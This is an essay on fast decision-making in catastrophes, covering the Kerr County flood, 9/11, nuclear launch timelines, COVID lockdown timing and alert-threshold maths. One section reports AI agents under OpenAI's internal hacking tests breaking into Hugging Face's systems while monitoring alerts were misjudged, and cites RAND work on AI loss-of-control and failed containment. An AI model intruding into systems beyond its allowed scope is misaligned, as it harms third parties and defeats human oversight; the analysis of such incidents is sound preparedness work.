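# Deciding in time: single decision-makers, delegation, fixed rules and automatic safeguards in fast-moving catastrophes

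## Why some disasters may leave no time to deliberate

Governments, companies and hospitals make most of their serious decisions by deliberation, in which people gather evidence, compare options and hear objections before anyone acts. Some disasters seem to move too fast for this. A flood, a missile attack or a failing power grid can do irreversible harm while the responsible people are still finding out what is happening. An old proposal is to let one person decide and act alone. Others are to give the decision to someone closer to the scene, settle it beforehand by a rule, or leave it to a machine.

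Investigators and reporters have reconstructed much of the flood that struck Kerr County, Texas, in the early hours of 4 July 2025 by the minute. The river at Hunt reached the "major" flood level at about 4 a.m., The Texas Tribune reported. At 4:22 a.m., already late, Hunt's volunteer fire chief asked the county's dispatchers to send a CodeRED, a recorded warning that goes out to phones. The dispatcher said a supervisor would have to approve it, according to radio recordings reviewed by CBS News. A sergeant approved it one minute later. The alert went out forty minutes after that, according to The Texas Tribune's *Top two Kerr County emergency officials say they were asleep* (2025). The sheriff and the emergency management director were asleep in the first hours and the county's top executive was out of town, according to PBS's *Kerr County's top leaders were asleep, out of town during initial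 hours* (2025). The flood killed more than 130 people across the region.

A night like that invites an argument in four steps:

1. Some disasters do irreversible harm within a short time of their first sign.
2. Deliberation among many people takes longer than that.
3. Acting too late is worse than acting without full deliberation.
4. So the decision must go to one person, to a delegate, to a rule or to a machine.

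Whether a disaster leaves time to deliberate depends on two intervals. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of the disaster to the last moment when action still helps. The response time is how long people need to detect the sign, verify it, report it, decide, and carry out the decision. If the response time is longer than the time available, even a perfect decision comes too late. Deciding is only one part of the response time, and in Kerr County it was a small part once the request had come in. Approving the alert took one minute and sending it took forty, so letting any dispatcher send it without approval would have saved only one minute.

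In other cases, officials may lose the available time looking for someone with the authority to decide. On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers in Cleveland were tracking United 93, a hijacked airliner, and asked whether anyone had requested military fighters. The Command Center of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told them that people higher up had to make that decision. Thirteen minutes later, the Command Center warned FAA headquarters that somebody would probably have to decide within ten minutes, and the official there replied that everybody had just left the room (History on the Net, *FAA and Air Traffic Control Discuss Scrambling Fighters*, 2001). The case for naming one decision-maker in advance looks much stronger here than in Kerr County.

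The claim that there was no time can also be wrong. Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River, lost 25 campers and two counsellors in the Kerr County flood. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., and the camp's director, Richard Eastland, called his son for help shortly after 3. Investigators working for the Texas Legislature concluded that the camp could have moved the girls to higher ground in the nearly two hours between, according to KSAT's *State investigators issue final Camp Mystic report detailing cascading failures* (2026). That is enough time for a short discussion and a walk uphill, at least for people who have a plan. At least 39 adults were on the site besides the teenage cabin counsellors, but nobody had given them a role in an evacuation or trained them for one, according to the investigators' report as covered in FOX 4's *New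 report details key failings by Camp Mystic during deadly 2025 floods*.

Whether late action is worse than hasty action is a value judgement that depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm is a warning, or an action taken on it, when there is no real threat. A missed alarm is a real threat that brings no warning or no action. A needless flood alert disturbs people's sleep, but people may drown if a real flood brings no alert, so a county can reasonably accept many false alarms. If it sends too many, though, people may stop responding. False alarms are much more dangerous when the emergency action is launching nuclear missiles, because one could cause the catastrophe that everyone fears.

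Sometimes people can escape the dilemma with a holding action, a reversible step that limits harm while they check the facts. The first fighter launch on 11 September was roughly such a step, since a controller could have called the pilots back. The senior air defence commander told his subordinate to scramble the F-15s and "get authorities later", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*. The launch did not help, because American Flight 11 hit the North Tower within about a minute of the order, and once the fighters were in the air nobody knew where to send them, so they circled off Long Island. The military had nine minutes between the first warning and the impact, the longest notice it had of any of the four hijackings. Acting before getting authorisation sped up the decision, but the commanders still lacked information.

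A fast-moving disaster does not necessarily require an organisation to give up deliberation. The organisation might keep time for it by detecting the danger earlier, holding a shorter discussion among fewer people, or taking a holding action. If none of that is enough, the speed of the disaster still does not settle whether to rely on a single decision-maker, delegation, a fixed rule or an automatic safeguard. One county may give its sheriff the last word while another wires its sirens to a river gauge, even if both agree about how fast the river rises.

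### What counts as an emergency

The definition of an emergency matters because anyone who wants to skip deliberation has a reason to claim there is one. *Basic Challenges for Governance in Emergencies* (Tanguay-Renaud, 2013) defines an emergency as a situation that poses a risk of serious harm and calls for an urgent response to avert or minimise it. A fresh ketchup stain on a white shirt doesn't qualify, because it is urgent but not serious. A fast-moving harm that nobody can realistically avert or reduce is a tragedy or a disaster, but not an emergency, because urgent action wouldn't help. The harm can be distant if the action needed to prevent it is urgent. Tanguay-Renaud gives the example of early Canadian settlers, who had to store food in summer or starve months later.

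Tanguay-Renaud argues against Carl Schmitt, the German legal theorist who held that the sovereign is whoever decides that there is an emergency and what to do about it. Tanguay-Renaud thinks a ruler can be mistaken about this, and that others can hold the ruler to account for the mistake. But he accepts that people may reasonably disagree about how serious a harm is or how little time remains, and that somebody with authority may then have to settle the question. So those with the power to act in an emergency tend also to have some power to decide when one exists.

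Two of his other points bear on the argument in steps. He thinks most emergencies leave room for some deliberation. A soldier who jumps out of the way of a bullet has no time to deliberate, but a military surgeon can weigh the pros and cons before operating, and a squad leader planning a rescue ought to think at least briefly about the risk to her own soldiers. He also asks what the people in charge could have done earlier. An action may be unavoidable in a crisis only because someone neglected to plan when there was time, and there is then some bad faith in pleading necessity. Before the river rose, Texas already required camps to have written emergency plans. Camp Mystic still had good options in June, though it may have had none left by the time the water reached the cabins.

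### Machiavelli, Locke and Hamilton on speed

The case for quick authority is centuries old, and its defenders have given different reasons why groups are slow. The Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli blamed their members' dependence on one another. In his *Discourses on Livy*, in the chapter *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, he observed that no council or magistrate in a republic can do everything alone, and that "it takes time to add these wills together". In the *Second Treatise*, John Locke (1690) complained that legislatures are not always in session and are usually "too numerous, and so too slow" for executive work. He also argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every accident, and that officials can do harm by rigidly applying a law to a case nobody foresaw.

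In *The Federalist 70*, Alexander Hamilton (1788) argued that the American presidency should be held by one person. He considered "energy" a leading part of good government and unity in the executive its first ingredient. "Decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" mark the proceedings of one man, he wrote, and they diminish in proportion as the number of people grows. This was partly because people who have given their advice and lost the argument often feel bound in honour to obstruct the result, so consultation can create resistance. He therefore objected to requiring a council's consent almost as much as to having two equal executives. Later writers on command call the arrangement he wanted sole authority, where one person may order an action without anyone else's consent.

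None of the three provided any measurements. Hamilton wrote that nobody would dispute the link between unity and energy, conceded that the experience of other nations taught little on the point, and relied on "reason and good sense". The general tendency he described is plausible, but nobody could use it to work out whether ten people would take ten minutes or ten days over a given decision.

Their claims are also narrower than they may look. Hamilton wanted speed only in the executive. He thought it was more often harmful than helpful in a legislature, since party quarrels promote deliberation and check the excesses of the majority. Machiavelli accepted decisions by a small group as well as by a single person, and praised Venice for letting a few citizens decide urgent matters on their own if they all agreed. The discretion Locke called prerogative lets a ruler act for the public good where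 no law applies, and sometimes against the letter of the law, but in many cases it lasts only until the legislature can conveniently meet. His example is demolishing an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door.

London faced that choice in 1666. The Lord Mayor, Thomas Bloodworth, had the authority to order houses demolished to make firebreaks, but he hesitated. By the time large-scale demolition orders came on Sunday night, the wind had turned a bakery fire into a firestorm that firebreaks could not stop.

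All three writers set limits on the power they defended. Machiavelli's Roman dictator could decide without consultation and punish without appeal. But the consuls appointed him for a short term and for one particular danger, and he could not take authority from the Senate or the people or remake the constitution. Machiavelli also relied on the citizens being uncorrupted. Some writers had blamed the office for Rome's later tyranny, but he answered that the damage came from long commands and from powers that citizens took for themselves. He also argued for setting up such an office in advance, because a republic without one must either keep its rules and perish or break them to survive, and once people are used to breaking rules for good ends, others will break them for bad ones.

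Locke held that prerogative must serve the public good, and that the people may restrict it by law when a ruler uses it for other purposes. He found no judge on earth to settle a dispute between a ruler and a legislature that only the ruler can summon, which left the people an "appeal to Heaven", in effect resistance. Hamilton required that the executive depend on the people and answer to them. He claimed that having a single executive makes this easier, because council members can blame one another, while the public can watch one person more closely. This is a good argument about assigning blame afterward, but removing a president who acted wrongly in an emergency does not undo the act.

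### Why the argument supposes good intentions

Short terms, appointment by others and answerability to the people are largely precautions against rulers who want the wrong things. The argument for a single decision-maker is most attractive when that worry is set aside, so its proponents often assume a benevolent decision-maker, a person or body that wants the best outcome for everyone affected. This assumption is useful even if such people are rare, because it rules out bad motives and lets us focus on other causes of failure, such as too little time, poor information and errors of judgement. If a decision-maker with perfect intentions would still fail for one of these reasons, choosing better people or watching them more closely for signs of ambition will not solve the problem.

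Locke considered nearly the same thought experiment. He wrote that a good prince who cares for his people "cannot have too much prerogative", and that the English had let their wisest kings extend it. Princes are human and make mistakes, he noted, but the people forgave these when the general aim was clear. He also repeated the saying that the reigns of good princes have been the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treat what the good ones did as precedent. Assuming a benevolent ruler doesn't remove that danger unless every later holder of the office is benevolent too.

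Camp Mystic is a sad example of how much a well-meaning leader can leave undone, even with a warning. Eastland, who was in charge, was checking weather apps obsessively that night, according to phone records described in FOX 26's *Texas investigative report finds fatal 2025 Camp Mystic flood deaths were preventable*. Counsellors had reported unsafe conditions at 12:45 a.m., and by 1:45 he was worried about the river. He died trying to rescue campers, and nothing in this account suggests he wanted anything but their safety. The investigators also found that nobody else at the camp was watching the weather, and that the camp had taken the counsellors' phones and given them no radios, so a counsellor who saw the danger had no quick way to reach him.

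Three other arrangements let people do at least part of their deliberating before the emergency, though short time, bad information and error remain problems for each. Delegated authority gives another person or body permission in advance to make specified emergency decisions, as when a county lets the dispatcher on duty send the alert. A pre-committed rule sets out beforehand what people will do if they observe a certain condition, called a trigger. Camp Mystic's rule for floods was that campers should stay in their cabins and wait for word over the loudspeakers. An automated safeguard is a device or program that detects the trigger and acts without waiting for a person, such as a siren that sounds when the river passes a set height.

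## How much time there is and how more can be gained

Response time has five stages: detecting, verifying, reporting, deciding and carrying out the decision. A minute saved at any stage helps equally, but some stages have far more minutes to save. The stage that loses the most time is the bottleneck. Handing the decision to one person helps only if the bottleneck is making the decision or finding somebody entitled to make it.

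The stages can overlap. People can keep checking a report while they pass it up, and crews can get ready before anyone gives an order. Speed at the end of the chain can also make up for delays earlier on. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, planned on taking 40 to 45 days to go to war, but by 1957 it needed only two hours (Knight-Boyle, 2025). With forces that fast, a president can decide later and still have the order carried out in time. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study of who may launch American nuclear weapons, Knight-Boyle counts this among the reasons presidents could take back launch powers they had lent to commanders.

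### A warning of nuclear attack

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the United States would use that time if it meant to fire back before the missile arrived.

| Minutes after launch | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Detect | A satellite picks up the heat of the rocket engines |
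| 1–4 | Verify | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Report | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | Report | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | Verify and decide | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight while the president deliberates |
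| 17–22 | Carry out | The president proves their identity, the Pentagon sends the order, and crews check it and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Carry out | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | Carry out | American submarines begin to fire |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes, but other estimates range from two to twelve. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, estimates that the president has two or three minutes at best to weigh the options, while a separate NTI brief puts the upper limit at twelve. The estimates probably differ because some include the time spent briefing the president and others count only the time left to weigh the options.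 Nobody could countermand the order afterwards if the warning turned out to be false.

Verification continues during those seven minutes. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, but radar may not confirm it until the fifteenth minute. In that case, the president has two minutes to act on a warning supported by both satellites and radar.

Deciding takes about a quarter of the half hour. The president already needs nobody's consent, so removing other people from the decision would not save time. The main constraint seems to be knowing whether the attack is real. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer (2018) noted that the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War. Better equipment might shorten the five minutes that Blair allows for reaching the president and the advisers. Halving that time would lengthen the president's seven minutes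 by more than a third, which would be useful but would not help anyone judge whether the warning was true.

Time pressure also leaves less room for checking warnings. Officers and intelligence staff would normally try to confirm a warning and bring in increasingly senior people before contacting the president. Knight-Boyle reports that if the warning showed a massive surprise attack, the commander would probably bring in the president immediately. The warning that seems to justify the largest response may therefore reach the president with the least human checking. According to Blair, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

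### COVID-19 in Britain and the price of a week

Governments have far more time to respond to an epidemic than to a missile, but they can still act too late. England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March 2020. A week later the government told people with a persistent cough or fever to isolate. On 16 March it advised household quarantine and social distancing, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2025 that the lockdown should have come one week earlier. According to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, that would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

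A week's delay can do so much harm because infections in an uncontrolled epidemic keep doubling. If they double every *d* days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/*d*). If the same measures had started a week earlier and people had responded to them in the same way, the epidemic would have followed the same course from a smaller start, and the share of infections avoided would have been 1 − 2^(−7/*d*).

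| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Infections avoided by acting a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 days | 5.9 times | 83% |
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 80% |
| 3.6 days | 3.8 times | 74% |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 62% |
| 12 days | 1.5 times | 33% |

The shortest of these doubling times comes from the early growth rate that Dropkin (2020) estimated from death records in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) used confirmed cases in England in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first, doubling every 3.6 days, and by about 6% a day once the voluntary measures took effect, doubling every 12 days. In their simulation, introducing the same measures a week earlier reduced confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000. This result matches the table, but the simulation also assumes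 steady growth, so it is not an independent check.

The delay also lengthened the lockdown. Cases fell by only about 4% a day under lockdown, and at that rate, undoing one week of growth at 21% a day takes 33 days. Arnold and colleagues found that if everything had happened a week earlier, England would have needed 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. So people who hesitated because they dreaded a lockdown had a reason to start it sooner.

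The Inquiry took its figure of 23,000 from a more elaborate model. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, simulated the spread of the virus among age groups, hospitals and care homes in seven regions of England, and fitted the simulation to deaths, hospital records, test results and antibody surveys. They estimated that 48,600 people died in the first wave. With a lockdown one week earlier, the model gave 25,600 deaths, which is 23,000 fewer. With a lockdown one week later, it gave 132,800. The 95% range for the 25,600 was 15,900 to 38,400, so even if the model is right, a lockdown one week earlier could have prevented roughly 10,000 to 33,000 first-wave deaths. Knock and colleagues also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had come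 earlier too.

The effect of a week's delay varied by region. The epidemic had started about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of the country, so regions were at different stages when the single national lockdown date came. Knock and colleagues estimated that one more week's delay would have raised deaths by 117% in London and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, though with very wide uncertainty.

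In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, who heads Britain's statistics regulator, objected to how the Inquiry had presented the figure. According to the executive summary, modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* called this more confident than the analysis allowed. Humpherson had also checked the simulation with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers. It had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, but the summary mentioned only the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" had been too definite, but he stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

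The dates matter more than the wording. In the simulated scenario, the government announces its voluntary measures on 9 March. The Inquiry says it was clear by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than people had thought. Some of the 23,000 deaths therefore resulted from detecting the epidemic late, and even a prime minister who decided instantly could have prevented them only by acting on much weaker evidence.

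Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, object to the model itself. *R* is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an epidemic shrinks when *R* is below one. Knock and colleagues let the trend in transmission change only at twelve selected dates, most of them dates of government announcements. When Wood and Wit let the trend change at any time and revised some assumptions about how quickly the disease progresses, they found that *R* had probably fallen below one some days before the lockdown. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* worked backwards from daily deaths and also found that fatal infections were falling before the lockdown. Wood and Wit conclude that the model is not a sound basis for estimating deaths under other lockdown dates.

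Their result mostly shifts credit from the lockdown to the measures that came before it, but they don't claim that lockdowns had no effect. Even if they are right, delay would still have been harmful, since those earlier measures could also have started a week sooner. The evidence that waiting led to many deaths is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 23,000.

Until about 13 March, the bottleneck was detection and verification. The Inquiry blamed limited testing and poor surveillance for the failure to see how far the virus had spread. Pym reported for the BBC, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, that containment had already failed by 12 March, but the scientific experts did not know this and so did not advise abandoning it. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that there were only 590 reported cases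 and ten deaths at about that time. He recalled that people could not really conceive how quickly such small numbers would become very large.

Officials may also have had the doubling time wrong. Citing the minutes of the government's scientific advisory group, the personal blog julesandjames (2023) reports that the official estimate was corrected from five days to three on 23 March. It also disputes later testimony that the group had recommended a lockdown a week earlier. A blog is weak evidence on a contested point. If it is right, the experts worked for most of March with an estimate that implied 2.6-fold growth during a week's delay, when the real growth was about fivefold.

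After 13 March, most of the delay came from making the decision. The UK locked down ten days later, although Italy had locked down on the 9th and Spain on the 14th. According to Pym's account of the Inquiry's report, Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization. The size of the deciding group explains little of the delay. The UK government often sidelined its Cabinet, a few ministers held authority in Scotland, and the Welsh Cabinet mostly decided by consensus, yet the Inquiry found all four UK governments too slow in March. These weren't independent cases, because the three devolved governments relied heavily on London. In the autumn the four governments acted more separately. Scotland's small group moved quickly, Wales took 18 days to act on advice, and the UK government, with its sidelined Cabinet, was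 also late.

### The first alert at OpenAI and the three weeks after it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing these agents' hacking ability internally, and its technical report gives the dates.

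On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research systems. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders took the affected system offline the same day. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its own data. On 19 July a further alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the agents again. On 20 July they connected the agents with the break-in, informed Hugging Face and took the first steps to contain the activity.

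The staff took more than three weeks from the first alert to understand what was happening, and then about a day to act. The delay came mostly from verification, or working out what an alert meant, and partly from reporting, because the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the activity in early July. A faster decision on 27 June would not have helped, because the on-call staff decided that day to carry on.

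It is uncertain whether stopping the test in June would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI made repairs after the alert of 5 July, and the intrusion happened anyway. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, and it has since been strengthening its response process.

A year before the incident, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) described much the same weakness in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Their study for the research organisation RAND covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, possibly with catastrophic results. They found no consensus on which warning signs to look for and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent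 checking, and a model might behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. The Hugging Face intrusion was much smaller than the disasters they had in mind, but it shows that people can receive a warning and not recognise an emergency.

### Making more time

People can often lengthen the time available, but they usually have to give something up before they know whether they will need the extra time.

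The most obvious way to gain time is to detect the hazard earlier. If the hazard grows by doubling, the gain depends on the doubling time. A surveillance system that notices an outbreak at a tenth of the size gains about 3.3 doublings. At the growth rate that Arnold and colleagues found, this comes to 12 days, slightly more than the ten that passed in England between 13 March and the lockdown. With a doubling time of five days, it would be nearly 17. This requires laboratories and staff that have little to do in most years, and it produces more false alarms, because many small outbreaks die out by themselves. Earlier detection would gain very little time against ballistic missiles, which satellites already detect within a minute. For AI, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers first agree on what loss of control is and how to recognise it. More monitoring would have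 been of limited use to OpenAI in June, because the tool sounded an alert and the staff misjudged it.

#### Nuclear forces that can wait

In nuclear strategy, it may be possible to remove the deadline altogether. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017) explains that the half-hour limit dates from the Cold War and was meant to let the United States launch its land-based missiles before attacking missiles could destroy them. Launching them would not stop any incoming warheads. A country with other weapons that can survive the attack could wait to see whether the warheads arrive. Submarines hidden at sea are the main example, and in Blair's timeline they begin to fire only after the first warheads have exploded.

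An analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) wants presidents to have the option of ordering such a delayed response, called "decide under attack". The analyst argues that time pressure may lead a president to fail to respond to a real attack or to retaliate against a false alarm, and that waiting reduces both dangers. Officials in Jimmy Carter's administration had similarly objected to the policy of launching under attack. They thought a president could decide within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so" (National Security Archive, 2019).

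If the attack is real, the country will probably lose its land-based missiles if it waits. Waiting also requires that a president or lawful successor survive, with some way to send the order. The United States keeps airborne command posts for this, one of which is always ready to take off within minutes, according to Knight-Boyle, and the Air Force has ordered the next generation of them. Cold War doctrine held that deterrence depended on being able to retaliate even after a massive attack with little warning, and some officers thought this meant firing early. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 described firing on warning as "the best military answer" to Soviet missiles launched from submarines.

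Much of the dispute is about how many submarines and communication links would survive an attack. If enough would, launching quickly adds little to deterrence and risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. If few would, there is a reason to launch quickly, but it may be better to spend money on making the submarines and links harder to destroy.

#### Stockpiles, rate limits and slower deployment

Stockpiles gain time because people have done part of the work of responding in advance, as the settlers did when they stored food in summer. How much time they gain depends on the hazard. A hospital that has 30,000 masks and uses 1,000 a day has thirty days to find a new supplier. If its use of masks grows by 21% a day, as English cases did in early March 2020, the same stock lasts a little over ten days, and a second 30,000 masks would add only about three more. Stockpiles therefore help much more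 in a steady shortage than in a growing epidemic. They also cost money, take up space, go out of date, and may not suit the disaster that happens.

A rate limit caps how quickly harm can build up. A bank that limits daily cash withdrawals gives customers some days to notice a stolen card. Similarly, England's voluntary measures in March 2020 lengthened the doubling time of cases from 3.6 days to 12, according to Arnold and colleagues' figures. Another week of hesitation would then have multiplied cases by 1.5 instead of 3.8. This is the best argument for an early holding action in an epidemic, even when officials still disagree about what should follow.

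Rate limits also slow down things that people want. Wood and Wit note that the Bank of England described the economic shock from the lockdown and other COVID measures as the largest in 300 years, and they warn that such shocks can lead to deaths later. By one estimate they cite, the health effects that followed the 2008 financial crisis took at least nine million years of life from the British population. The extra loss from a barely restrained COVID epidemic would have been about three million years. The comparison is rough, and Wood and Wit accept that nobody can predict how many deaths the lockdowns will cause in the long run. But it suggests that a restriction meant only to buy time can do lasting damage, even if governments can lift it in a day.

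People can also slow the introduction of the hazard itself, if they control it. When they introduce a risky technology or lift a safeguard in stages, the first failures appear while few people depend on the change. In 2021, for example, all four UK governments postponed planned reopenings after the Delta variant of the coronavirus appeared, so that more people could get vaccinated first. The delay meant that the public had to live with restrictions for longer.

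In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI systems in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. A slower pace would delay any benefits of the new systems, and a company or country that slowed down alone might fall behind. The extra months would be of little use unless researchers used them to work on the gaps that Somani and colleagues identified, such as the lack of agreed warning signs and of reliable ways to contain a system.

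#### Hazards that leave no time

Some hazards give no early sign, or move at a speed that the people threatened cannot change. According to Blair, cruise missiles launched from quiet Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. That would leave no time to respond before impact, so no arrangement for making decisions could stop the strike, however few people had to agree. A president could still retaliate with surviving forces. A failure in a power grid can spread within seconds, before an operator has understood the alarm. An AI system that gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed might be impossible to contain by the time people began to discuss it. People have to do whatever deliberating they can about such hazards before the first sign appears.

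## When to stop gathering evidence and act

People who receive a warning and still have some time can act on it, wait for more evidence, or do nothing. Acting on a false alarm and ignoring a real threat both cause losses. Waiting usually makes the decision more accurate, but a real threat may do harm in the meantime. British ministers faced this choice between 13 and 23 March 2020, as did OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, when they let the test continue. Statisticians, doctors and seismologists all use some form of the same calculation to work out which option is best.

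### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *F* the loss from acting on a false alarm, and *M* the loss from ignoring a real threat. Both losses are relative to making the right choice, so acting on a real threat counts as no loss. People who act lose *F* if the threat is not real, so their expected loss (the average over many similar cases) is (1 − *p*)*F*. People who do nothing have an expected loss of *pM*. Acting is better than doing nothing when

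*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so people should act when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally bad, people should act once the threat is 50% likely to be real. If a missed alarm is 99 times as bad as a false one, the threshold falls to 1%, so people should act on many warnings that are very probably false. If a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a missed one, they should wait until they are 99% sure.

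In medicine, the rule comes from Pauker and Kassirer, who described it in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. *B* is *M*, because failing to treat a sick patient forfeits that benefit, and *H* is *F*, so the two formulas are the same. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious patch on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

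In earthquake warning, the best alert threshold can be far from the obvious one. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated ten million earthquakes and a warning system that instantly had the size and location of each. Even this system could predict the shaking at a given spot only to within about a factor of two. For a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity, the results depended heavily on the level of certainty required for an alert.

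| Probability of damaging shaking needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes that bring an alert | Alerts that turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

Alerting at a 50% probability of damage misses most damaging earthquakes, because small earthquakes are so common that the few that shake unexpectedly hard outnumber the large ones. Minson and colleagues considered a user for whom the damage costs 100 times as much as the protective action. Alerting at 50% would cut this user's losses by 28%, while alerting at 5% would cut them by 80%, even though 79% of the alerts would be false. Under the threshold rule, this user should act at 1%.

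### Rare threats and false alarms

To use the rule, people need to know how probable the threat is once an alarm has sounded, and this is often much lower than the quality of the sensor suggests. Suppose a threat is real in 1 period in 1,000. A sensor catches 99% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods. A second sensor is equally good, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Over 100,000 periods, the average results are:

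| | Real threats | Quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| All periods | 100 | 99,900 |
| First sensor alarms | 99 | 999 |
| Both sensors alarm | 98 | 10 |

After one alarm, the chance that the threat is real is 99 out of 1,098, or about 9%. Quiet periods are so much more common than threats that even a 1% error rate produces about ten false alarms for every true one. After two alarms, the chance rises to 98 out of 108, or about 91%.

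Now let *M* and *F* both be 100. The threshold is then 50%, so it takes two alarms to justify acting, and the second must come soon enough. Someone who trusted the first alarm because the sensor is "99% accurate" would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

### What waiting costs

The second sensor takes time to report. Let *d* be the harm that a real threat does during the wait and that later action cannot undo. People who wait will act only if the second sensor alarms. If it misses a real threat, they lose *M*, which already includes *d*.

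| After the first alarm, people wait and | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| the threat is real and the second sensor alarms | 8.93% | *d* |
| the threat is real and the second sensor is silent | 0.09% | *M* = 100 |
| the threat is not real and the second sensor alarms | 0.91% | *F* = 100 |
| the threat is not real and the second sensor is silent | 90.07% | 0 |

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives the expected loss from waiting, which is about 1 + 0.0893*d*. Acting at once has an expected loss of 91, because 91% of first alarms are false. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 9.02. Waiting is therefore best as long as 1 + 0.0893*d* is less than 9.02, or *d* is below about 90.

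If *d* is above 90, the best choice is to do nothing. A late action could then save less than 10 of the 100, while a needless one would still cause a loss of 100, so even two alarms would not justify acting. This weakens the argument that a fast-moving disaster calls for immediate action, because time pressure makes waiting less attractive without making the first alarm more likely to be true. Acting at once on a single alarm would be better than doing nothing only if *M* were at least about ten times *F*.

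Often nobody knows exactly when time will run out. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on how computer programs make decisions in limited time, describes the resulting trade-off. An agent that responds immediately meets the deadline, while one that deliberates longer may choose better but risks missing it. In the example, if missing the deadline means losing the full 100, *d* is 100 times the probability that the deadline passes during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile unless that probability exceeds about 90%.

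In earthquake warning, waiting even a few seconds for a better estimate leaves people less time to act. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed data from the earthquakes that struck Türkiye in February 2023. A warning program called EPIC could send an alert within four seconds for the larger one, of magnitude 7.8, but from so little data it put the magnitude at only about 7. Another method, which kept collecting data until the stronger shaking was due, estimated 7.5. With a low alert threshold, EPIC's quick estimate still gave up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning in some areas of strong shaking.

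### Reversible first steps

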